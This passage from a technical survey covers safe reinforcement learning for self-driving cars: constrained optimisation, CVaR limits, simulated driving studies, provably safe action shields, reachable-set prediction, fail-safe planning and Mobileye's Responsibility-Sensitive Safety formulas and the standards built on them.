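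An alternative to the Lagrangian is *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). CPO tries to respect the limit at every update instead of raising a price until the policy complies. From the current policy π, it looks for a new policy π′ that solves

maximise E[(π′(a|s) / π(a|s)) · A(s, a)]
subject to J_C(π) + (1 / (1 − γ)) · E[(π′(a|s) / π(a|s)) · A_C(s, a)] ≤ d
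and E[KL(π, π′)] ≤ δ

A is the advantage for reward, and A_C is the equivalent for cost: the extra cost expected from taking action a in state s. The first line favours actions that bring more reward than expected. The second predicts the new policy's cost from experience gathered with the old one. This prediction is reliable only if the two policies are similar, so the third line limits the difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

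Achiam and colleagues derive a bound on how far the expected cost can exceed its limit after an update. The version of the update with the strongest guarantees would learn too slowly, so CPO approximates it. *TRC* (2023) describes the practical calculation, which treats the reward and cost as linear near the current policy and the KL divergence as quadratic. Even the exact bound would apply only to the average cost, so it could not rule out a collision on any particular trip.

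### Costs that weigh the worst outcomes

An average cost can hide large differences between trips. Suppose one policy follows other cars slightly too closely and incurs a cost of 1 on each of 100 trips, while another incurs no cost on 99 trips and a cost of 100 on the last. Both average 1 per trip, but the second is more worrying.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst 5% of trips, CVaR is 1 for the first policy and 20 for the second, so a limit of 5 would rule out only the second. The measure comes from finance, where investors use it to limit portfolio losses (*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2025). *TRC* builds on CPO but replaces the limit on expected cost with a limit on CVaR. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies the idea to a driving planner that considers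 many possible futures. At each time step, the planner ranks these futures by how badly they violate a safety margin and penalises only the average violation among the worst ones.

CVaR is useful when costs vary in size, for example with impact speed. If every collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, CVaR only rescales the average cost. With one collision in a million trips, the worst 1% is 10,000 trips, one of which includes the collision. The CVaR is therefore one in 10,000, which is 100 times the ordinary average, so a limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other.

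Strict limits on the worst outcomes can also leave a car with no permitted action. To avoid this, *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lets its CVaR-based filter on the vehicle's controls accept a small, capped amount of risk at each step, but penalises the filter for doing so.

### Driving experiments

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 compare constrained and unconstrained RL in simulated traffic. They use PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that also learns from stored experience from earlier versions of the policy.

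In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) test driving at a junction without traffic lights, where the car turns left, turns right or goes straight on through traffic that follows a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. Lian and colleagues use a junction with lights in the CARLA simulator. A cyclist may ride through a red light, or hesitate and then accelerate, while one car follows a metre behind the self-driving car and another drives alongside it. Hu and colleagues test on two routes, one through two junctions with lights in dense traffic and a longer one that includes a roundabout and a motorway.

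| Study and test | Without a constraint | CPO | Standard Lagrangian | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues, average of three manoeuvres | 13.7% (SAC with a penalty for small gaps) | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Lian and colleagues, junction with cyclist | 44% (PPO) | 34.3% | 23% | 9% |
| Hu and colleagues, two junctions | 26% (SAC) | – | 21% | 3% |
| Hu and colleagues, long route | 24% (SAC) | – | 17% | 5% |

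The percentages are the share of test trips with a collision; Leng and colleagues also count leaving the road. The standard Lagrangian method had fewer collisions than the unconstrained policy in all four tests, but most gains were modest. Leng and colleagues' test most directly compares a constraint with a well-designed penalty, and the difference was only about one percentage point, well within the spread of the results. CPO did worse than both, despite its theoretical guarantee. In Lian and colleagues' test, it also did slightly worse (34.3% against 30.5%) than TRPO, an unconstrained method that similarly limits how much the policy changes at each update.

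The studies' own methods did much better, but they include more than a constraint. Leng and colleagues also gave their policy an attention mechanism, a network component that learns which surrounding vehicles matter most. Plain SAC had collisions on 15.2% of trips. Adding only the risk-aware part reduced this to 7.6%, while adding only attention reduced it to 4.3%, so better processing of the scene helped more than the safety method did. The risk-aware part also changes individual actions. If the learned cost estimate for an action is too high, the program adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps until the estimate falls below a threshold.

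Hu and colleagues train a model to predict how nearby drivers will respond to one another. They use its risk estimates both in the training constraint and during the test drives. If an action looks too dangerous, the program changes it at random. Their results therefore measure the combined effect of constrained training and learned action checking. On the two-junction route, a simple rule-based driver that stayed in its lane using the Intelligent Driver Model matched their 3% collision rate, but it collided on 32% of the longer trips.

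Lian and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of constrained training, because their additions are used only during training. They address conflicts between constraints. If the car brakes for the cyclist, the vehicle behind may hit the car, so the two costs push the policy in opposite directions and can cancel out. For every action, their method gives each cost an extra weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on how difficult the limit on that cost has been to meet so far, the danger at that moment, and a fixed priority that favours the cyclist.

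Plain PPO hit the cyclist on 36% of trips and never collided with the car behind. The new policy hit the cyclist on 2% of trips and collided with the car behind on 3%, so part of the improvement came from replacing one kind of collision with a less harmful one. Without the fixed priority, collisions with the cyclist rose to 9% of trips, and the total collision rate doubled from 9% to 18%. Someone therefore still has to decide how much each kind of collision matters, even when training sets the multipliers. The evaluation used only 100 trips per method, too few to be confident that the new policy's 9% total is better than the best competing variant's 16.5%.

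A policy can also violate its safety constraints less by hardly driving. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained in CARLA with PPO and a Lagrangian method had a route score of only 0.077 and still had a collision rate of 0.233.

None of these studies tests whether constraints still help when a policy is trained for very many steps. Lian and colleagues trained for 4 million steps, while Gigaflow needed a trillion to master its hardest merging test. A constraint that improves a briefly trained policy may make little difference to one trained for 250,000 times as many steps.

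### Combining constraints with imitation

Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, has used a related method on public roads. In *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), a model trained on human driving proposes several paths for the car, and RL learns to choose among them. This is easier than inventing a path and keeps the driving similar to a person's.

Two learned functions evaluate each proposal. One estimates the future reward, such as progress along the route, and the other estimates the future risk. The choice takes place in three steps:

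1. The program removes every path whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Separate estimates can cover different risks, such as hitting another vehicle or the road's edge.
2. If any paths remain, a task policy chooses among them to obtain a high reward.
3. If none remains, a recovery policy takes over and chooses a path with low risk until the car is back in a safer state.

The limit applies to each decision as well as to the average over many trips. Collisions are rare in the training data, so the researchers also pass the cost of a collision back through many earlier steps at once. The risk function then learns sooner which choices led to the collision.

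In the Waymax simulator, Booher and colleagues' method collided in 16.8% of scenes, compared with 41.3% for the imitation model alone and 18.0% for plain SAC. It left the road in 21.7% of scenes, compared with 14.2% for imitation alone. The researchers attribute the high failure rates largely to the model that proposes the paths, whose errors in the car's heading build up over time. Any method that chooses among proposed paths has this weakness, because it cannot take a safe path that was not proposed. Gigaflow's policy, which did not have this restriction, collided in 0.43% of its Waymax scenes, although the two tests used different settings.

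On 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro's own data, the method had 82% as many collisions as imitation alone and got stuck 55% as often. With hand-designed backup paths added, it got stuck only 17% as often as imitation alone, but had 88% as many collisions. Some collisions were unavoidable because the other road users in these scenes did not react to the car. For the road tests, Booher and colleagues describe individual successes, such as creeping forward to see before crossing a road where traffic does not stop, but give no collision rate.

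The risk threshold does not guarantee safety, because the risk function is a trained network. If the network underestimates the danger of a path, an unsafe path can pass the check.

### What a cost limit permits

Training may never bring a policy within its safety limit. Lian and colleagues counted each collision as 50 units and set a limit of 0.1 for each road user, which allows a collision with each one on 0.2% of trips. In the final tests, their policy had collisions with the cyclist on 2% of trips, the car behind on 3% and the car alongside on 4%, which is 10 to 20 times the permitted rate.

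A policy that meets its limit can still be dangerous in particular situations. Suppose the limit is one collision per 100,000 trips, and one trip in 1,000 includes a left turn across fast oncoming traffic. A policy that crashes on 1% of those turns and nowhere else meets the limit exactly. A fleet making a million trips a week would have ten collisions a week, all on those left turns.

The average also describes only the traffic in the training simulator. Yan, Cui and colleagues warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) that limits on expected cost still permit violations, especially early in training and when conditions differ from those the policy trained in. If real drivers leave smaller gaps than the simulated ones did, the same policy's collision rate can exceed the limit.

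Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded from their variance argument that the safety limits had to lie outside the learned policy. In their design, RL sets only the car's goals, such as its speed, its position in the lane and which vehicles to let through. A conventional planner then calculates the path, subject to hard constraints that training cannot change.

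## The case for checking every action against what others could do

Engineers can let the learned policy drive and add a safety layer to check its actions, instead of handing the whole path to a conventional planner. The safety layer deals only with the car's current situation, using the positions and speeds measured by the sensors, whereas the policy has to learn in advance how to handle every situation it might meet, including some that hardly occur in a billion simulated kilometres. The safety layer needs no experience of accidents, and its guarantee is the same for a badly trained policy as for a good one. However, it needs a model that covers everything that could happen next.

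### The safety function

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the logic that these methods share. They define a safety function φ for an action a in a state s:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the action is verified as safe, and 0 otherwise

The *provably safe action set* contains every action that passes this check:

A_φ(s) = {a | φ(s, a) = 1}

The check never accepts an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one because it has to allow for the worst case. The more safe actions it rejects, the more needlessly cautious the car becomes.

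An action can avoid a collision for the next half second and still make a later one unavoidable. A car heading for a wall 5 metres away at 15 m/s has not crashed yet, but nothing it does will prevent the crash. The safety function therefore accepts an action only if every state that could follow is safe and offers at least one action that also passes the check. The guarantee follows by induction. A parked car has a safe action, which is to stay where it is. If the car takes only verified actions from then on, each one leads to a state with another verified action, until the end of the trip.

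No program can examine every possible future, so the check usually shows that one known manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, will still be available after the action. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and the next 22 metres of road will stay clear whatever others do. Each action lasts 0.5 seconds, and the car can brake at 8 m/s². An action with acceleration a passes if the car could still stop within the 22 metres afterwards:

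15 × 0.5 + ½ × a × 0.5² + (15 + 0.5a)² / (2 × 8) ≤ 22

| Acceleration for 0.5 s | Distance during the action | Stopping distance afterwards | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s² | 7.75 m | 16.00 m | 23.75 m | masked |
| 0 (hold speed) | 7.50 m | 14.06 m | 21.56 m | allowed |
| −2 m/s² | 7.25 m | 12.25 m | 19.50 m | allowed |
| −4 m/s² | 7.00 m | 10.56 m | 17.56 m | allowed |

After half a second of accelerating, the car would have more than 14 metres of clear road but need 16 metres to stop, so accelerating fails the check. Holding speed passes with less than half a metre to spare. If the clear stretch has not grown by the next decision, only braking at nearly full strength will pass. In moving traffic, the vehicle ahead has usually driven on by then, and the car can keep going.

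The result also depends on how quickly the brakes respond. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, holding speed would need 26.1 metres, and only one of the four actions in the table, braking at 4 m/s², would pass.

### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

Krasowski and colleagues group existing methods by how they keep the policy within the safe set. Suppose the policy in the example outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

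- *Action replacement* discards the proposal and executes a safe action instead. This can be a random choice from the safe set or a fixed fail-safe action, such as full braking.
- *Action projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposal. Here that means accelerating at about 0.4 m/s², which uses up the 22 metres exactly.
- *Action masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. The policy can then only hold its speed or brake.

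Researchers often call such a component a shield. In an early version by Alshiekh and colleagues from 2018, the policy output a ranked list of actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one.

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* that a replacement action can differ so much from the proposed one that the car never completes its task. Masking requires the program to work out the whole safe set, which is easy for a short list of actions but hard when the policy can choose any steering angle and acceleration. They therefore use projection. Their program calculates where all the available actions could take the vehicle and keeps track of which action leads where. It excludes actions that could lead to a collision with an obstacle, and an optimiser then finds the smallest change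 to the proposed action that turns it into one of the remaining actions. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the method has controlled simulated drones, simulated cars on a highway and a small physical racing car.

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two standard control tasks, neither of which involves driving: balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated four-rotor drone. They used five RL algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. Policies without protection broke the safety limits during training, even after their performance had levelled off. Policies protected by any of the three methods never broke the limits.

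On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. One reason is that projection moves the system to the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions may remain at the next step. The car that accelerates at 0.4 m/s² has the same problem because it has no margin left. Small rounding errors can also leave the optimiser without a solution, so a projection method needs a fallback.

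Training went best when the policy lost some reward each time the safety layer intervened. Without this penalty, the policy receives the safe substitute's reward even when it proposes an unsafe action, so training does little to discourage unsafe proposals. With the penalty, both replacement and projection earned more reward than the average unprotected policy, so safety did not reduce performance on this task. However, there were no other agents around the drone, and Krasowski and colleagues could calculate its safe states in advance. In traffic, the safe states change whenever another road user moves.

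The ranking may also differ for cars. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2022 driving study by Wang in which a policy with masking reached the goal less often than one with projection, possibly because the masked policy could choose from only three actions.

### Predicting everything that others could do

To check that 22 metres of road will stay clear, the safety layer must predict how other road users will move. Most planners predict what each one will probably do. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, instead compute a reachable set, which contains every position and speed that a road user could have at a given moment under stated physical and legal limits.

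Their first limit is on acceleration. Suppose another car is travelling at 10 m/s and can accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 8 m/s². After one second, its centre must be within 4 metres of the point 10 metres ahead of where it started. After two seconds, it must be within 16 metres of the point 20 metres ahead. These circles soon cover the whole road, so Koschi and Althoff calculate further sets from other limits and keep only the area where all the sets overlap. By default, they assume that other vehicles:

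- stay on the road and out of lanes meant for oncoming traffic
- exceed the speed limit by no more than 20%
- do not reverse or turn more tightly than their steering allows
- keep a safe distance when they follow the ego vehicle or merge in front of it
- give way to road users who have priority

Each set includes every movement that its limits permit, so the overlap includes every movement that respects all of them. If the programmers leave out a traffic rule, the overlap gets larger and the car becomes more cautious, but the guarantee still holds. When someone exceeds a limit, the program widens its prediction for that road user. It had to do this for pedestrians' acceleration in 6.9% of cases on the road.

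The method also accounts for people the sensors cannot see. The program looks for places at the edge of the car's view from which someone could enter its path, and puts an imaginary road user at each one, which could be moving at any permitted speed. At one simulated junction where two vehicles and a cyclist blocked the view, the program added three moving vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. Imaginary pedestrians would also make the car slow down beside a parked van, a behavior that training in Gigaflow does little to teach.

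Even a perfect check could not prevent every collision, because another driver can always run into the back of a stationary car. The aim is therefore *legal safety*, a guarantee that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision as long as others keep to stated rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) presents a safety layer that provides this guarantee in urban traffic. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a similar aim but relies on formulas for safe distances. According to the online magazine Inverse, Pek and colleagues' guarantee does not cover malicious driving, such as deliberately steering into traffic.

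Koschi and Althoff point out that if every road user met this standard, there would be no collisions. Among drivers who often break the rules, however, a legally safe car could still be hit often, because the guarantee only limits the collisions that the car itself causes.

### Keeping a fail-safe manoeuvre ready

A car's reachable set, meaning all the places it could be at a given time, grows quickly as the prediction extends further ahead. Five seconds ahead in dense traffic, the surrounding cars could be in so many places that almost no plan would avoid all of them. A safety layer that required the whole plan to avoid these places would therefore bring the car to a halt.

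The way round this is to verify only the beginning of the plan, together with a way out. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the steps, which the program repeats each time the planner proposes a new path:

1. The planner proposes a comfortable path based on what others will probably do.
2. The safety layer computes the reachable sets of the other road users.
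3. It finds the last point on the path from which the car could still avoid all of these sets by braking or swerving.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre. This must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place or following another vehicle at a safe distance.
5. If this succeeds, the car starts along the new path. Otherwise, it continues with the plan that the layer verified in the previous cycle, including the fail-safe manoeuvre at its end.

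The car therefore always has a verified plan. The car begins at a standstill, and whenever the layer cannot verify a new path, the old plan is still valid. In ordinary driving, the car seldom carries out the fail-safe part of a plan, because a new verified plan replaces it first. If the car does start to brake, it can return to normal driving as soon as the layer verifies a new path.

Pek and Althoff plan the fail-safe manoeuvre without machine learning, because they want a planner that always finishes in time and that others can audit. They simplify the problem by planning the car's motion along the road first and then its sideways motion. Verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in the three driving scenarios they describe in detail.

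They tested the layer in 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. In one, they deliberately used a bad planner, which chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the safety layer stopped the car just in front of it. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder. The car also steered around a foam pedestrian in its lane.

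Pek and colleagues had a similar result with a planner that did not account for other road users. The car executed only safe paths in critical situations from real traffic. The team had recorded these situations in Munich and rebuilt them in simulation, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. Together, these tests are good evidence that the layer's protection does not depend on how good the planner is. However, the experiments on the physical car used simple scenes, and neither planner was a trained policy.

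### Trained policies with a safety layer

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while avoiding another car and a pedestrian. The policy could accelerate, hold its speed, brake moderately or brake hard. Before training, the researchers divided positions and speeds into a grid. For each state and action, they calculated P, the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision:

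P(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. P is 1 once the turn is complete and 0 after a collision. The program starts from these values and repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. The mask then removes every action for which P is 0.9999 or less. For the scene with both a car and a pedestrian, Bouton and colleagues calculated the permitted actions for each separately and allowed only those on both lists. If none remained, the self-driving car braked hard.

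They ran 10,000 simulations of this scene with each of four drivers.

| Driver | Collisions | Average time steps to complete the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| RL with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Random choice among the permitted actions | 0.00% | 87.3 |
| RL choosing among the permitted actions | 0.00% | 28.5 |

The random driver had learned nothing and still never crashed, so the mask prevented the collisions, while RL made the car three times as fast. Without the mask, the researchers could not find a collision penalty that made the car both as safe and as fast. When they raised the penalty to 5 points, against 1 point for completing the turn, the car stayed where it was.

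This mask provides a weaker guarantee than a reachable set, because it permits up to one collision in 10,000 turns. At that rate, 10,000 simulations would produce about one collision, so seeing none does not show that the true rate is lower. The mask also used the same model of other road users as the test and, unlike a car on a real road, had access to the direction the other car would turn.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff of the Technical University of Munich tested a worst-case safety layer on the inD dataset, which contains recordings of traffic at junctions in the German city of Aachen. They removed one vehicle from each recorded scene and trained a policy with PPO to reach that vehicle's destination. The policy could choose the fail-safe manoeuvre or one of 63 actions, each combining a lane change,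 a direction at the junction and one of seven accelerations.

Their safety layer uses two checks to mask unsafe actions. The lane check requires the car to keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and applies similar limits to lane changes. The junction check works out the earliest time each other vehicle could reach the area where its path crosses the car's, and treats the area as occupied from then on. An action passes if the car could stop before the area or leave it in time. The fail-safe manoeuvre is therefore either full braking or, for a car already crossing, accelerating out of the junction and then braking.

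The table shows results on scenes the policies had not trained on. Each cell gives the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination, then the share in which it caused a collision.

| Junction | No safety check | Lane check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way, Bendplatz | 65.9% / 4.1% | 75.8% / 1.9% | 29.9% / 0.0% |
| Four-way, Frankenburg | 44.4% / 7.2% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 25.3% / 0.0% |
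| T-junction, Heckstraße | 75.0% / 1.4% | 71.2% / 2.4% | 28.8% / 0.0% |

With both checks, the car never caused a collision, in training or afterwards. Neither check achieved this alone. But Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff made the task easier by removing pedestrians and cyclists, giving the policy exact positions with nothing blocking its view, and leaving out scenes that began in a state they could not verify as safe.

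In *Towards safe reinforcement learning-based traffic control via safety-layer action correction*, Liu and Mihaylova (2026) added a safety layer to PPO for an automated vehicle in simulated mixed traffic. They report no violations of the safety constraints and training performance competitive with that of a policy trained with penalties instead of a safety layer.

### How much progress the caution costs

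Critics of safety layers say that a car that prepares for everything others could do will hardly move, and the Aachen results support them. With both checks, the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination fell by between 43% and 62%. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff also left out a fourth, more complex junction because the car mostly stopped there when the safety layer was active.

They attribute the low rates mainly to conservative settings, and suggest that including traffic rules in the check would help. The junction check ignored traffic signs and lights, so it had to assume that any approaching vehicle might drive into the junction. A car with priority would therefore wait for drivers who were about to give way to it. Using recorded traffic may have made this worse, since recorded drivers do not slow down to let a waiting car through.

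The lane check, by contrast, raised the share of completed trips by about ten percentage points at the two four-way junctions and reduced collisions. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff suggest that the policy learned better because it had fewer and safer actions to choose from. At the T-junction, both measures were slightly worse than without any check.

Bouton and colleagues' mask reduced progress much less. With another car and a pedestrian at the junction, the masked policy took 28% longer to turn than the unmasked one. With only another car it took 52% longer, but with only a pedestrian it was 24% faster. The unmasked policy had some collisions in all three scenes, so part of its speed came from taking risks.

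Pek and Althoff measured how often their safety layer would intervene in ordinary traffic. They recorded a human driver on four drives along a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich, then ran the layer on the recordings as if a planner had proposed the driver's actions. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. They examined each failure by hand and judged nearly half of them justified, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The unjustified interventions made up 0.87% of all checks. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff believe that passengers would not have noticed this immediately, although at the drive's average speed this means braking at about 2 m/s².

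These figures show that a worst-case check can leave normal driving almost undisturbed. They may differ for a trained policy, which could propose riskier actions than a human driver or, if trained with the layer, learn to avoid interventions. The driver also had priority on most of the route, so the drives included few of the situations that stopped the car in Aachen.

About 60% of the layer's unjustified interventions happened because, as in Aachen, the prediction did not include right-of-way rules. Koschi and Althoff, who tested their prediction on the same route, describe a case in which the planner found no safe path because the prediction allowed for an oncoming vehicle turning across the car's lane. Adding priority rules would shrink the reachable sets and let the car proceed, but the guarantee would then also depend on the oncoming driver giving way.

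## The case for fixed safe distances and duties of care

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can have other vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, there may be nothing the car can do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to show that absolute safety, which requires actions that no accident can ever follow, is impossible. Engineers could only keep the car out of such a position by leaving it parked, because driving on any motorway with more than two lanes leads to it.

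The three researchers work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They promise instead that the car will never cause a collision and will make up for other people's mistakes where it reasonably can. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no single car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. Mobileye's promise resembles the legal safety that Pek and colleagues' layer provides, but its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), uses fixed formulas for how much distance is enough instead of computing everywhere that other road users could be. RSS also prescribes what each party must do when the distance is too small and assigns responsibility if they collide.

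RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts usually work out what was reasonable after an accident. Mobileye wants to settle it beforehand, starting from five rules:

1. Stay far enough back that you never hit the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave enough room when you move in front of others.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if another road user fails to yield.
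4. Drive more carefully where something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any collision that you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

### The safe following distance

The formula for the first rule assumes the worst that the car in front may reasonably do. The front car, travelling at speed v_f, brakes at b_max until it stops. The rear car, travelling at v_r, needs ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a_max during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops. This gives three distances:

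- the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² before it starts to brake
- it is then travelling at v_r + ρ a_max, so it needs a further (v_r + ρ a_max)² / (2 b_min) to stop
- the front car travels v_f² / (2 b_max) before it stops

The rear car stops short of the front car if the gap between them at the start is at least

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

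For example, two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² in that time, while the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s before it brakes. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 124 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 56.3 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 83 metres. The table shows how the gap changes with the two braking rates.

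| Rear car brakes at | Gap if the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Gap if the front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 83 m | 94 m |
| 6 m/s² | 42 m | 53 m |
| 8 m/s² | 21 m | 32 m |

The familiar two-second rule would give 60 metres at this speed. RSS can require much more or barely a third as much, depending on the value of b_min, which published accounts define differently. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) defines it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) define it in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* as the least that the car's brakes can deliver. The first definition leads to long gaps and gentle braking, and the second to short gaps that are safe only if the car makes an emergency stop.

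### From distances to responsibility

When the gap falls below d_min, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and prescribes a *proper response*. During the response time, the rear car must not accelerate at more than a_max. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. Anyone who breaks these limits is responsible for a collision that follows.

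Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car that follows this procedure never hits the car in front. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, and no collision can happen while the gap stays safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car begins its proper response at exactly the distance that the formula gives as enough to stop. The response ends with a safe gap or a standstill, and the same argument then applies again. The proof requires that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never rolls backwards.

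In traffic, the car makes this calculation separately for each neighbour. Each calculation may cap the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest cap. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up to get away from someone behind it. If it did, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

RSS treats sideways distance in a similar way. It assumes that each of two neighbouring cars may drift towards the other during the response time and then correct. If the sideways acceleration is 1 m/s² in both the drift and the correction, each car could move 25 cm, so they need 50 cm between them plus a small margin. A situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If the cars were already side by side, whichever is moving towards the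 other must stop moving closer. If one was already behind the other in the same lane, it must brake. This rule distinguishes a reckless cut-in from ordinary tailgating, even though both can end with one car hitting the back of another.

Under RSS, a car with priority at a junction may drive on normally as long as the other car can still stop before entering its path. The safety layer tested on the Aachen recordings had no such rule. Even with a green light, however, a driver under RSS must brake for a car stuck in the junction on red if there is enough distance.

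The fourth rule requires a compromise, because a car that had to allow for a vehicle emerging from behind a building at any speed could never pull out. RSS therefore lets the car assume a maximum speed for vehicles it cannot see. It may also assume that a pedestrian hidden by a parked car will not jump out in front of it. A car that obeys every formula could still hit a child who shoots out from behind a parked car on a fast electric bike. Mobileye defends this kind of assumption by arguing that a car that was ready for such a child would have to drive so slowly on a residential street lined with parked cars that it blocked the street. No human drives that way, so in Mobileye's view society has already accepted some of this risk.

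### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. A rear car has no way to measure how hard the car in front can brake, so someone has to decide what maximum braking rate, b_max, it may assume. A higher b_max covers more vehicles but makes the rear car drive more defensively. If b_max were unlimited, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still.

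Underestimating how hard the front car can brake can lead to a serious collision. Suppose the rear car in the example keeps the 21-metre gap, which allows for a front car braking at 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at a relative speed of about 11 m/s (40 km/h), even though it responded exactly as RSS requires.

Regulators had fixed few such numbers by January 2022, when IEEE (2022), an engineering standards association, summarized its work on the subject. It cited a German rule that lets automated cars assume vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN regulation for automated lane keeping that treats any need to brake at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency.

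IEEE's own standard, IEEE 2846, followed in April 2022. For a set of common scenarios, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer must at least consider. When the car follows another vehicle, these include a maximum braking rate for that vehicle. When a pedestrian crosses the road, they include a maximum walking speed and response time. But the standard gives these limits as symbols and sets no pass or fail criteria for a given scenario. Developers choose the values, so two companies could both follow the standard and keep very different gaps.

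Choosing the values from evidence is difficult. A literature review that accompanied the standard covered 30 technical documents, in which the maximum speed of a pedestrian ranged from 1.8 m/s for walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker. A car designed around the higher figure would have to allow for every pedestrian running as fast as an Olympic sprinter. IEEE (2024) has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and validate the values. The IEEE working group excludes perception errors from the standard and states that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

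Developers of automated cars play a large part in this work. Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired the group for more than two years. In June 2022, IEEE reported that Francesca Favaro of Waymo had become acting chair, with Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary. The members also include universities and governments.

### A learned driver with a separate checker

RSS sets limits on driving but does not specify how to drive within them, so engineers can combine it with a policy trained by RL. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* describes one way to do this, the simplex architecture. An advanced controller drives the car while a second module monitors the RSS condition. If the gap becomes unsafe, the module switches to a simple controller that carries out the proper response, then switches back once the gap is safe by a clear margin. The safety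 proof covers only the switching and the simple controller, so the advanced controller does not need to be verified.

Mobileye has used RL with RSS since at least 2018. Mobileye (2018) described a test fleet in which software trained by RL proposed assertive, smooth and humanlike actions. According to TechTime's *Mobileye Begin Autonomous Fleet Tests*, the RSS layer rejected any proposal that broke an RSS rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend the safety constraints for extreme cases and want a policy that rarely triggers them.

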